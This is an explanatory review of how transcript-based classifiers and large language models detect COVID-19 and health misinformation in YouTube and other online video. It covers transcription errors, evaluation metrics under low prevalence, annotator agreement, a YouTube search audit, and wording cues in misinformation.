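# Detecting COVID-19 and Health Misinformation in Online Video with Large Language Models, and Where Detectors Fail

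## How a video is turned into text and judged

Health misinformation is false or misleading information about illness, treatment or prevention that may cause harm, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Much of it circulates as video. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers labelled widely viewed posts from October 2025 in four European countries, on five topics that tend to attract false claims. They put the share of misinformation at about 12% on YouTube and 25% on TikTok. About 43% of the misinformation they found across six platforms was about health.

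YouTube receives about 720,000 hours of new video a day, according to a figure quoted in *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (Matos, Lima and colleagues, 2026). No staff of fact-checkers could watch all of it, so researchers have built detectors, which automatically label a video or a claim as misinformation or not. In most of these systems, software transcribes the speech and a language model classifies the transcript, without processing the video itself. The model may be a small one trained only for this task, or a large language model (LLM), a general text model that follows written instructions, such as GPT-4o or Gemini.

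### From speech to a block of text

In an invented example, a fourteen-minute YouTube video is titled "Garlic, vitamin D and COVID: what worked for my family". The speaker talks about cooking and sleep for ten minutes, then claims in the eleventh that garlic water cures COVID-19 and that the vaccine is not safe.

The first step is speech recognition. A modern system is a single model trained on years' worth of recordings and their transcripts to convert sound into the most probable sequence of words. Researchers who study YouTube can often skip this step because the platform supplies the uploader's subtitles or automatic ones. Otherwise they run a recogniser themselves. Matos and colleagues used OpenAI's Whisper, which returns text in segments of at most 30 seconds.

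The usual measure of transcript quality is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in a human transcript. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) report in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* that the best systems on a public leaderboard reach about 4.4%. In their own, harder test, they ran a variant of Whisper on relaxed conversation by thirteen young men with Yorkshire and East Midlands accents, recorded with good microphones in a quiet room. Errors made up around 10% of the transcripts, and most of the substitutions changed the meaning.

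The word error rate also gives every mistake the same weight. If the speaker says "I was at home", a transcript that drops "at" and one that inserts "not" both have an error rate of 25%. In the garlic video, "the vaccine is not safe" could be transcribed as "the vaccine is now safe", which reverses the claim but counts as one error in roughly 2,100 words. A bad transcript can also read normally. In the noise tests in *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-operated memory assistant, the word error rate nearly doubled while missing words stayed below 0.27%. The errors were wrong words that read fluently, so a reader or classifier would find no gaps that revealed them.

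A transcript leaves out everything on the screen. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026) says that tone, pacing and the order of turns in a conversation are lost too, and argues that this is why checking methods designed for written claims fail on spoken dialogue. Without tone, for example, a sarcastic "sure, garlic cures everything" looks sincere.

Next, the researcher combines the transcript with the video's other text. In *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, which measured COVID-19 misinformation in YouTube search results, Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024) used the title, description, transcript and tags (keywords that uploaders add to help people find their videos). They left out viewers' comments, which had been the least useful feature in early trials.

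The combined text then has to fit the model's input limit, which is measured in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and averages about three quarters of a word in English. Jung and colleagues kept the first 1,024 tokens for their fine-tuned classifiers. For GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM priced by the token, they kept only 500 to save money. The garlic video runs to about 2,800 tokens, so a limit of 1,024 would cut the text off at around the fifth minute. The classifier would receive the suggestive title, the cooking and the sleep advice, but neither of the false claims.

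Christodoulou, Salamanos and colleagues (2023) avoided this loss by using sliding windows in *Identifying Misinformation on YouTube through Transcript Contextual Analysis with Transformer Models*. The program divides a long transcript into overlapping windows, classifies each one and combines the results. A transcript of L tokens needs ⌈(L − M)/S⌉ + 1 windows, where M is the window length and S is the distance between the starts of consecutive windows. With 512-token windows that overlap by 80%, S is about 102 and the garlic video needs 24 windows. The false sentences would appear in about five of them, so a simple majority vote would still classify the video as free of misinformation.

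False claims often make up a small part of a long video. Matos and colleagues describe a 55-minute recording in which fact-checkers marked 16 false claims. In their main dataset, built from statements by Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro, 2,355 passages contained a known false claim and 336,855 segments did not. Current LLMs accept far longer inputs than the models of 2023, so most transcripts no longer need to be cut. Researchers must still decide how much a minute of false claims should count in the verdict on an hour-long video.

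### Two kinds of model

A fine-tuned classifier learns in two stages. First, a model such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa learns general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text, typically by predicting hidden words. Researchers then train it on labelled examples, here transcripts marked as misinformation or not, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. The finished classifier can do only this task. It takes little computing power to run and gives each video a score for every class.

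With a prompted LLM there is no second stage of this kind. The researcher writes an instruction that describes the labels, adds the video's text and receives an answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples. A few-shot prompt contains a handful, and these guide the answer without changing the model's weights. Jung and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer as a public health expert, to quote the passages that supported its label and to justify its choice; their few-shot version included five worked examples. (Christodoulou and colleagues use "few-shot" in a different sense, for a method that does train a model, on very few examples.)

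The two kinds of model have different weaknesses. A classifier learns the task only from its training examples and uses anything in them that separates the classes. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* by giving a simple classifier only the 40 most frequent words of each dataset. In several datasets, it still predicted the labels far better than chance. In one collection of tweets, posts containing "vaccines", "immunity" or "pfizer" consistently had the label "false". A detector trained on such data can score well by reacting to the topic. An LLM also has knowledge from its general training, so it depends less on the examples. However, that knowledge has a cut-off date, the LLM's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, and a provider can replace the model from one month to the next.

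The last step is deciding whether to flag the video. If a classifier produces a score, the operator chooses the threshold for flagging. Flagging every video that scores above 0.5 catches more misinformation than flagging only those above 0.9, but it also wrongly flags more acceptable videos. A prompted LLM usually returns only a label, so the operator has no threshold to adjust unless the prompt asks for a degree of confidence. A flag may lead to removal, a warning label or human review, and the tolerable number of mistakes is very different in each case.

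### Veracity and stance

A veracity label marks content as true or false, while a stance label records whether a video supports a known false claim, opposes it or does neither. Stance detection identifies the author's position and, as the survey *Rumor Stance Classification in Online Social Networks* (2022) points out, does not judge truth.

The difference matters because a debunking video repeats the false claim. A doctor might answer the garlic video with one that says, "People are saying that garlic water cures COVID-19. It does not, and here is why." The two transcripts share a topic, a vocabulary and one almost identical sentence, so a program that looks for the false claim will find it in both.

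In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how often models mistake rebuttals of misinformation for misinformation. They took pairs of social media posts, one making a false claim (for instance, that the COVID-19 vaccine is an experimental gene therapy) and one rebutting it, and asked several models which posts were misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10% of the rebuttals and GPT-3.5 Turbo 22%. An older RoBERTa classifier, trained on fake news articles, flagged 98% of the rebuttals and 95% of the real misinformation, so it was flagging nearly everything on the subject. These rates are weak evidence of how video detectors perform in 2026, because the posts were short written texts and newer models have replaced all of those tested, but any detector of health misinformation has to avoid the same mistake.

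Jung and colleagues chose stance labels. Their annotators began with finer categories, and the team later merged neutral videos, irrelevant videos and videos on the origins of the virus into a single class, "neither", because none of these supports or opposes misinformation. Stance labels depend on a list of false claims, which Jung and colleagues took mainly from the COVID-19 misinformation policy that Google developed with the World Health Organization. A video that invents a new falsehood takes no position on any claim in such a list, and any error in the list makes the labels that depend on it wrong.

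### What the scores mean

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 videos (2%) are misinformation and the rest are acceptable, and that a detector labels 85% of each group correctly. It flags 170 of the misinformation videos (true positives, TP) and passes the other 30 (false negatives, FN). It passes 8,330 of the 9,800 acceptable videos (true negatives, TN) and flags the other 1,470 (false positives, FP). The moderator's queue then holds 1,640 flagged videos, about nine in ten of them acceptable.

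The common measures summarise these four counts in different ways:

- Precision, the share of flagged videos that are misinformation, is TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall, the share of misinformation videos that the detector flags, is TP / (TP + FN).
- F1 combines the two for one class: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share correct in each class: ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].
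- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation between the detector's labels and the correct ones.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading when one class is rare. A program that labeled every video here as free of misinformation would detect none of it but still have 98% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

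If half of the 10,000 videos in the test set were misinformation, the same detector would still be right on 85% of each class.

| Measure | Half the videos are misinformation | 2% are misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Recall | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | 85% | 10% |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Test sets in this field often resemble the middle column. Christodoulou and colleagues, for instance, used 652 misinformation transcripts on vaccines and 636 others. A balanced set is a sensible way to train a model and to compare it with rivals, but its precision figure describes the test set as much as the detector. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) set out the relation in *Prevalence Determines Precision*:

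precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Here π is the prevalence, the share of misinformation in the pool. TPR is the recall, and FPR is the share of acceptable items that the detector flags. The demonstration uses a detector of market-moving financial announcements, which could be checked against official calendars. Its precision averaged 95.5% in two pools where real announcements were common, but was 18.3% in a third, where about one candidate in ten was real.

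At the 12% prevalence that Science Feedback measured on YouTube, the 85% detector would have a precision of 44%, and at TikTok's 25% it would have a precision of 65%. Both prevalence figures apply only to the selected topics. The share of health misinformation across a whole platform must be much lower, because the platform also carries videos on subjects such as music and football. At 2% prevalence, half of the detector's flags would be correct only if it flagged no more than about 1.7% of acceptable videos, instead of 15%.

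The formula holds only if the two rates stay the same across pools of videos, and they may not. A detector is less likely to wrongly flag a football clip than a vaccine lecture, so its false positive rate on a whole platform could be well below its rate on a test set of health videos. A pool full of debunking videos could raise it. Only a test on a sample of videos from where the detector will be used can show its rates there, so a balanced test set is not enough.

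### The people behind the labels

All of these scores compare the detector's output with labels that people assigned, and those people do not always agree. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with statistics that correct for the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement. If two annotators each flag 10 videos in 100 and agree on 90 of the 100, chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), also handles missing labels and can count some disagreements as more serious than others.

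Jung and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 1,988 videos and obtained a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, which by convention counts as substantial agreement. An earlier project on pseudoscientific videos, also with three workers per video, had a kappa of 0.14. All three workers chose different labels for 89 videos in the Jung study, and the paper's first author chose the final label for those.

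Agreement between annotators is not a strict ceiling on a classifier's score, though researchers have often treated it as one. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that it approximates the best score a classifier can reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed by simulation, in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, that a model can exceed it. Their simulated annotators made random slips, which largely cancel out in training, so a model trained on the labels agreed with the annotators better (F1 of 0.67) than they agreed with each other (0.58). The advantage shrank, and could vanish, when the annotators used information that the model lacked, as happens when annotators watch a video and the detector reads only the transcript.

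Low agreement between annotators makes a detector's test score harder to interpret. If one label in ten is wrong, a detector that is always right scores about 90%, and a two-point gap between detectors may be due to labeling errors. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because annotators may share the same misconception.

Some of the disagreement comes from content that a true-or-false label does not fit. Authorities may disagree about a claim, as they have about where the virus came from. A video may lead viewers to a false conclusion even though every statement in it is accurate. A speaker may offer an opinion ("I don't trust this vaccine") or personal testimony ("I drank garlic water and felt better in two days"), which may well be sincere but which nobody can check. Some dataset builders have added labels for these cases. Thibault and colleagues sorted claims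 into true, false, mixed and unknown. After pilot tests, Science Feedback's fact-checkers added "unverifiable" for opinion and subjective experience, and "borderline" for posts that feed a misleading narrative without necessarily stating a falsehood. When they counted borderline and abusive posts along with misinformation, YouTube's figure rose from 12% to 27%.

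## Detecting COVID-19 misinformation in YouTube search results

The first detectors of health misinformation in video were small statistical models. Some used the speaker's words, and others used the viewers' comments or the uploader's keywords. The YouTube search audit by Jung and colleagues later tested all of these sources on one collection of COVID-19 videos, and compared fine-tuned classifiers with an LLM.

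### Detectors before the audit

For *Towards Automatic Detection of Misinformation in Online Medical Videos*, Hou, Loeb and colleagues (2019) collected 250 YouTube videos about prostate cancer, some through neutral searches and some through searches such as "prostate cancer miracle cure". Urologists rated each video from 1 (no misinformation) to 5. The 132 videos rated 1 counted as trustworthy and the other 118 as misinformative. This standard was strict, since a video with no false statements could still count as misinformative if it promoted one therapy without mentioning risks or alternatives.

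The detector was a support vector machine, a classic method for finding the boundary that best separates two classes. It used 7,379 measurements of each video's language, sound and audience, and classified 74% of the videos correctly. Accuracy was 72% with only word and word-pair frequencies from the transcript, 62% with only audience figures such as views and likes, and 58% with only sound.

The urologists agreed on 92% of a small sample, but Hou and colleagues counted ratings within one point of each other as agreement. A 1 and a 2 therefore counted as agreeing, even though the detector had to learn to classify a 2 as misinformative and a 1 as not. Forty-three of the 118 misinformative videos were rated 2.

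In the first months of the pandemic, Medina Serrano, Papakyriakopoulos and Hegelich (2020), in *NLP-based Feature Extraction for the Detection of COVID-19 Misinformation Videos on YouTube*, classified videos using viewers' comments instead of speech. Comments are plentiful and quicker to label than videos. The researchers watched videos linked from social media posts about a man-made virus or a bioweapon, and kept 113 that asserted a conspiracy theory with certainty and 67 that were factual. They then trained a RoBERTa classifier to recognise conspiratorial comments and calculated the share of such comments under each video. A support vector machine classified 81.1% of the videos correctly using this share alone, 83.9% using the words of the first 100 comments, and 89.4% using both. Using titles, it classified 62.7% correctly, no better than labelling every video as misinformation.

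Moderators face a harder task than the one in this study, because Medina Serrano and colleagues left out videos that raised suspicions without endorsing them, as well as videos with twenty comments or fewer. They had also trained their comment classifier on a tenth of the comments under the misinformation videos and none of those under the factual ones, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

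*It is just a flu* (Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) used far more data, with 5,734 videos on COVID-19, vaccines, masks and the flat Earth. This is the pseudoscience project whose crowd workers agreed so little (a kappa of 0.14). Dropping the 915 videos on which all three workers differed raised the kappa only to 0.24, though the majority labels matched the first author's well in a check of 600 videos. A neural network used each video's title and description, tags, transcript and top 200 comments, and reached an accuracy of 0.79. But 4,409 of the videos were in the class "other", so always predicting "other" would have given an accuracy of 0.77.

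In *Classifying Vaccine Misinformation in Online Social Media Videos using Natural Language Processing*, Schmidt, Thoms and colleagues (2024) counted medical subject headings, the terms the US National Library of Medicine uses to index publications, in 32 videos on COVID-19 vaccines. The videos came from YouTube and its lightly moderated rival BitChute. The team expected credible videos to contain more of these terms, but the misinformation videos contained more (88 on average, against 78). The best result, 92%, came from a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and here used only the sentiment of the transcript and the number of hashtags.

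That 92% is very weak evidence. All 15 genuine videos came from YouTube and 14 of the 17 misinformation videos came from BitChute, so labeling only the BitChute videos as misinformation would have been right for 29 of the 32 (91%). Schmidt and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the videos and tested on the rest, about 25. They tried 168 feature combinations with each of four classifiers, and some of those 672 runs will score high by luck on so few videos.

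Christodoulou and colleagues went back to using only transcripts. On their 1,288 vaccine transcripts, a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an accuracy of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.88, the best result of the early detectors. That performance did not carry over to 408 videos with unanimous labels from the Papadamou collection, where the three fine-tuned models scored 0.51 or 0.52. Answering "science" every time would have scored 0.55. The team's few-shot training method reached 0.72 on the same videos. The second collection was smaller and covered more subjects, and either difference could explain the drop.

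The constant answer is a useful yardstick for all of these scores:

| Detector | Videos | Best accuracy | Always answering with the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 250 | 74% | 53% |
| Medina Serrano and colleagues | 180 | 89% | 63% |
| Papadamou and colleagues | 5,734 | 79% | 77% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 32 | 92% | 53% |
| Christodoulou and colleagues, vaccines | 1,288 | 94% | 51% |
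| Christodoulou and colleagues, pseudoscience | 408 | 72% | 55% |

### The audit's videos and labels

From 30 January to 9 February 2023, Jung and colleagues audited YouTube, which means they tested it from the outside by behaving like its users. They ran twelve bots, or automated browsers, that searched YouTube from three cities in the United States and three in South Africa. Each city had two identical bots that made the same searches at the same time, so any difference between their results measured random variation in YouTube's search.

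The bots used 48 English queries on eight topics of misinformation, which fact-checkers at the African organisation PesaCheck had chosen. The queries ranged from "5g conspiracy" and "bill gates vaccine chip" to "garlic", each combined with words for COVID-19. The bots sorted the results by relevance (YouTube's default), upload date, view count and rating. The searches returned 915,440 results, but only 10,139 different videos.

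Annotators labelled 3,075 videos, including 143 from the earlier Medina Serrano collection. In total, 820 videos supported COVID-19 misinformation, 837 opposed it, and 1,068 did neither. The remaining 350 were unavailable or not in English. The annotators followed Google's COVID-19 policy and guidance from the US and South African health authorities. They also counted the uncritical use of terms such as "Kungflu" as support for misinformation, so the label covers more than false medical claims.

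The crowd workers' agreement of 0.62 was far higher than in the Papadamou project. The two projects differed in both their tasks and their working conditions. Jung and colleagues paid $0.24 per label, compared with $0.03 in the Papadamou project, and admitted only workers who had scored full marks on a qualification test.

The researchers set the crowd workers' pay after timing other researchers, who took about a minute and a half per video on a sample that ran from 26 seconds to 42 minutes. If the crowd workers went at a similar pace, they must have judged many long videos from the title, the description and a few moments of footage. Both the label and a shortened transcript could then miss a false claim made ten minutes into a video, and the test would not penalise a detector for missing it too.

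### Sixty-two classifiers on 273 videos

The 2,725 usable English videos supplied the training data and a test set of 273 videos. A first attempt with five classes had an accuracy of only 0.71, so the team merged three of them, including the one for the virus's origin, into "neither". They then tested 62 classifiers on the three-class task. A classifier that always answered "neither" would have an accuracy of about 0.39.

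The table shows the best version of each kind of model. The counts are calculated from the rounded accuracies, and the last column gives the 95% range due to testing on only 273 videos.

| Model | Accuracy | Videos right, of 273 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.85 | about 232 | 0.81–0.89 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, fine-tuned | 0.81 | about 221 | 0.76–0.86 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | 0.79 | about 216 | 0.74–0.84 |
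| Support vector machine | 0.78 | about 213 | 0.73–0.83 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 0.75 | about 205 | 0.70–0.80 |

GPT-4 Turbo and the support vector machine, a method from the 1990s, performed about equally, differing by about three videos. GPT-4 Turbo used no labelled videos, while the support vector machine was trained on more than two thousand.

DeBERTa-large classified about 16 more videos correctly than GPT-4 Turbo. Whether this gap would persist on new videos depends on D, the number of videos that exactly one of the two models got right. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, treats the gap as significant at the 5% level if 16/√D is greater than 1.96, which requires D to be at most 66. D could be as low as 16, if GPT-4 Turbo also missed every video that DeBERTa-large missed, or as high as 98, if the models had no errors in common. DeBERTa-large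 was probably the better detector, but the paper gives no error bars, and the gap may not be statistically significant.

Testing many versions of a model on the same videos also inflates the best version's score. This helped the support vector machine, which had 36 versions, more than DeBERTa-large, which had one.

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy varied little across settings. Adding five worked examples to the prompt gave 0.78, the same as the matching prompt without examples. Shortening each field of a video's text to its first 500 tokens also gave 0.78, against 0.76 for the full text. Jung and colleagues suggest that the long prompts may have been too complex for the model. But with 273 videos, that difference amounts to between four and seven correct answers, too few to show that shorter text is better. Shortening the text does not seem to have done much harm on this test, perhaps because the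 annotators had not gone far into the long videos either.

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so mistaking a debunking video for misinformation costs a detector no more than mistaking it for a neutral one.

### Titles, transcripts and comments

To find out which inputs mattered, Jung and colleagues trained support vector machines on one field at a time, using fastText to represent each word as a list of numbers learned from a large body of text. Accuracy was 0.64 for titles, 0.62 for tags, 0.60 for descriptions and 0.49 for the top 100 comments. Accuracy for transcripts is given as 0.64 in the paper's discussion but 0.58 in its full table of results. By either figure, the title was at least as useful to this classifier as the whole transcript. Title and transcript together reached 0.71, so the transcript contained some evidence that the title lacked.

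Medina Serrano and colleagues had found the reverse: comments were predictive and titles were useless. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. The earlier one separated firmly conspiratorial videos from factual ones, all about the origin of the virus and all with more than twenty comments. People who comment on a video that calls the virus a bioweapon often repeat the theory. The audit covered eight topics, had a large "neither" class and included newly uploaded videos, which had had little time to attract comments.

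Accuracy also depended on how the words were represented. With all five fields as input, it rose from 0.64 with plain word counts to 0.78 with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. Medina Serrano and colleagues used TF-IDF for their comments, while the audit's figure of 0.49 comes from fastText. When the audit's classifiers used TF-IDF, adding comments to the title, description and transcript raised accuracy from 0.73 to 0.75 in one version and left it at 0.76 in another. Comments therefore appear to have added little once the classifier had the video's own text.

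Other results also suggest that comments are a weak signal. Papadamou and colleagues ran an ablation test, removing inputs to see what each contributed. Comments alone had the lowest F1 (0.68), though tags, the best single input, scored only slightly higher (0.72). In *Misinformation detection on YouTube using video captions*, Jagtap, Kumar and colleagues (2026) turned to captions after finding that views, likes, dislikes and comments did not distinguish misinformation from other videos.

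Comments also have practical drawbacks as evidence. Tizzani and Mejova (2026), in *Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content*, followed 7,213 vaccine-related YouTube videos from the day after upload. The median video strongly in favour of vaccination had no comments, while medians for videos against it were between 10 and 18. Comments under videos against vaccination tended to agree with the speaker, while those under videos in favour contained many attacks. A detector that counts hostile or conspiratorial comments could therefore flag an accurate video because of its audience. It would also have to wait for people to comment, and videos against vaccination typically reached 90% of their views within about 18 days.

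### What the searches returned

Jung and colleagues used DeBERTa-large to label the English videos that no person had labelled, roughly two thirds of the total. With the human and model labels combined, 31.55% of the top-10 search results supported COVID-19 misinformation, 36.03% opposed it and 32.42% did neither.

The 31.55% figure depends heavily on the queries. Someone who types "plandemic" or "bill gates exposed" is already looking for a conspiracy theory. When Papadamou and colleagues searched for "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" in December 2020, they found no pseudoscientific videos among the top 20 results, though they manually checked only the videos their classifier had flagged. So the figure is an estimate for people who search for suspect topics. It is also averaged over four ways of sorting the results, and most users never change the default.

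To compare the two countries, the audit used a score that gives more weight to higher places in the list:

score = Σ xᵣ(n − r + 1) / [n(n + 1)/2]

Here n is the number of results and r is a video's place in the list. The value xᵣ is 1 for a video that supports misinformation, −1 for one that opposes it and 0 for the rest. In a list of ten, a supporting video adds 0.18 in first place and 0.02 in tenth.

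South African bots received significantly more misinformation in the top 10 results than American ones (p < 0.001, effect size 0.49, conventionally medium). With the default sorting by relevance, the effect size was 0.86. The scores were −0.21 for South Africa and −0.26 for the United States, so the results leaned against misinformation in both countries. Replacing one neutral video in eighth place with one supporting misinformation would produce a gap of about 0.05.

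Those two facts are compatible because the effect size measures how consistently one group ranks above the other. Each country had 30 scores, from three cities over ten days, and under the default sorting every South African score was higher than every American one. But the bots repeated the same 48 searches each day, so the 30 scores are not independent. Averaged over all four ways of sorting, the difference between the countries was only about 0.01, and in the top 40 and top 50 results the American bots received more misinformation.

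Sort order made a much larger difference than location. Results sorted by upload date or rating leaned towards misinformation in both countries, with scores between 0.09 and 0.16.

The classifier is wrong on 15% of videos, which could distort these findings. To check, the first author hand-labelled all 185 videos that the classifier had labelled in the top 10 results for the 5G topic, and repeated the comparison of countries. The effect size was 0.84 with the hand labels and 0.80 with the classifier's labels. This supports the 5G finding, but the team had chosen that topic because it had the largest effect, so its result was the least likely to change. The Bill Gates topic would have been a harder test, since the countries' scores there were 0.01 and 0.02.

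The comparison between countries also deserves more trust than the percentages, because a mislabelled video has the same wrong label in both countries and can distort the difference only where YouTube ranks it differently. Labelling errors can distort the overall share of misinformation even where the rankings are the same. If the detector caught 85% of videos supporting misinformation and wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of the others, an observed share of 31.55% would correspond to a true share of 29% to 33%. Those rates are assumptions, and having people label a third of the videos will have reduced the error.

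The researchers labelled the 784 non-English videos by hand because the classifier had been trained only on English. They found these videos by running two language-identification programs on the titles and other text, then checking the videos that either program flagged. To label them, they used Google Translate and help from colleagues who spoke the languages. Leaving these videos out would have removed about 8% of the videos from an audit partly motivated by reports that YouTube neglects misinformation in languages other than English.

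Automatic screening can miss such videos. In a later study of conspiracy theories, *Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube*, La Rocca, Corso and Pierri (2025) asked people to label 125 videos whose text had passed automatic screening as English, then discarded 38 because at least one annotator marked the video as being in another language.

### Tests of newer models

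GPT-4 Turbo's score comes from a November 2023 version, and LLMs have improved a lot since then. The later tests cover related subjects and mostly use small models.

La Rocca and colleagues tested open-weight LLMs, whose parameters anyone can download, on the text of 2,515 YouTube videos, 897 of which were labeled as conspiracy videos. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama 3.3, had 70 billion. Without examples, the text-only models caught most conspiracy videos but also flagged many videos that weren't, and a model that also received the thumbnail did worse. On a sample of ordinary YouTube videos, a fine-tuned RoBERTa performed nearly as well as the larger LLMs.

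The prompt may have caused some of the false alarms. The question in it was whether the transcript "talks about a conspiracy theory or not", and debunking videos also talk about conspiracy theories. People also found the task hard. Two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.33 on 87 videos where the detectors had disagreed.

Tizzani and Mejova, whose study is closest to the audit, asked GPT-4o mini for a stance on vaccination. They took up to 20 passages of 100 words from each video, each around a term such as "vaccine", and averaged the model's answers. Unlike cutting a transcript after a fixed number of tokens, this can capture claims made late in a video, as long as the speaker uses one of the search terms nearby. The model agreed with the researchers on 165 of 200 passages (82.5%). Of the 35 errors, 31 involved the middle label, "neither", and only four confused support with opposition.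 The researchers agreed with each other on 58 of 60 passages, so the model still had room to improve.

That 82.5% is not comparable with the audit's 0.79, because it applies to opinions about vaccination in short passages, while the audit's figure applies to support for listed falsehoods in whole videos. A speaker can oppose a vaccine mandate without making any false claim.

Jagtap and colleagues used three classes much like the audit's (misinformation, debunking and neutral) and reported an F1 of 0.96 for LLMs that read the captions, against 0.90 for an older type of neural network. Because the 0.94 on vaccine transcripts did not hold up, a score this high needs to be confirmed on a second collection before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

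Researchers have also started to use newer models in audits. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) used a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4-nano to examine breast-cancer misinformation in TikTok search, but the model judged each result from a single screenshot, without a transcript. To flag a result, it had to paraphrase the claim and point to visible evidence for it.

None of these studies tested a leading 2026 model on COVID-19 videos. Jung and colleagues have published their labels and classifier, so repeating the 273-video test would be easy. A high score might overstate a new model's ability, though, because its training data may have included the published labels. Tizzani and Mejova also note that YouTube phased out its stricter COVID-19 rules in 2023, the year of the audit, so a model that matched the old labels could flag videos that YouTube now allows.

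## Wording that detectors use as evidence

People who spread health misinformation may choose different words from people who don't. For example, they may sound angrier or tell more stories. A detector could then find misinformation partly by its style, without any medical knowledge. Several teams have looked for such differences in COVID-19 texts, mostly tweets and other short posts.

### Measuring style

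The simplest method is to count words by category. The 2015 dictionary of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that social scientists often use, sorts about 6,400 words into 93 categories, such as anger, death and positive emotion. A text's score in a category is the percentage of its words that are in that category.

Suppose the speaker in the garlic video says, "My neighbour got the shot and a week later she was dead. I was angry. They knew it could kill people and never told us." The passage has 25 words, and two of them ("dead" and "kill") concern death:

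death-word rate = 2 / 25 = 8%

The count ignores meaning. If a doctor replies, "The vaccine did not kill her," one word in six concerns death, a rate of 17%.

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and words. Two are common:

- Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)
- Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

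A higher reading ease score means the text is easier to read, and the grade level is the US school year a reader needs to have reached to understand it. The speaker's passage has three sentences and 30 syllables, which gives a reading ease of 97 and a grade level of 1.8.

Some persuasive techniques have no fixed vocabulary or typical sentence length. To study these, researchers ask people to label the techniques in the texts by hand.

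### True and false posts compared

Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison, in *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Accurate COVID-19 Information versus Misinformation*. They took 14,058 misinformation tweets and 20,000 random others from 6.7 million original tweets posted between March 2020 and July 2021. The misinformation contained more words for negative emotion (a correlation of 0.131 with the label), anger (0.126) and death (0.109). The other tweets contained more words for positive emotion (0.126) and for affiliation, or belonging with others (0.200).

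These correlations are weak. If word rates followed a bell curve, a detector that used only anger words would label about 55% of each group correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The word "Gates", which reflects topic rather than style, had a stronger correlation (0.204) than anger words did.

A classifier assigned the labels by matching tweets with 12,748 claims that fact-checkers had examined. Its F1 for misinformation was 0.70 on claims that were not in its training data. If it was more likely to label angry tweets as misinformation, that bias created part of the difference between the two groups. The tweets in the comparison group were also not necessarily accurate, since the group could contain any tweet that the classifier had not labelled as misinformation.

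Three years earlier, Shahi, Dirkson and Majchrzak (2020) found the opposite pattern in *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter*. They collected 1,500 tweets that fact-checkers had cited, 1,274 of them rated false and 226 partially false. These tweets contained fewer tentative words, fewer words for anger, sadness and death, and less emotion overall, positive or negative, than 163,096 other COVID-19 tweets. The two groups did not differ significantly in words for anxiety.

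Shahi and colleagues also compared the false tweets with the partially false ones, which included misleading posts and real pictures with false captions. They found no significant difference in wording, so detectors may struggle to tell half-truths from outright falsehoods by style. With only 226 partially false tweets, they could have missed a small difference, but probably not one as large as the anger difference in the later study.

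In *Characterizing COVID-19 Misinformation Communities Using a Novel Twitter Dataset*, Memon and Carley (2020) compared users rather than individual posts. Using hand-labelled tweets, they classed 1,697 users as informed, because they mostly shared accurate information or corrected falsehoods, and 1,043 as misinformed. After removing suspected bots, they ran LIWC on all the remaining users' COVID-19 tweets. Informed users had higher scores for pronouns (7.97 against 6.53) and for function words such as "the" and "of" (33.90 against 29.32).

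Memon and Carley read this as a sign that informed users told more stories, perhaps about relatives who had caught the virus, but they did not count the stories. Earlier research had linked heavy pronoun use to opponents of vaccination, so storytelling does not reliably distinguish informed users from misinformed ones, although an anecdote can mislead.

The table shows how misinformation, or the users who spread it, differed from the comparison group.

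| Words or score | Mu and colleagues | Shahi and colleagues | Memon and Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | More | Less | Not reported |
| Emotion overall | More negative, less positive | Less of both | No significant difference in tone |
| Death | More | Less | Not reported |
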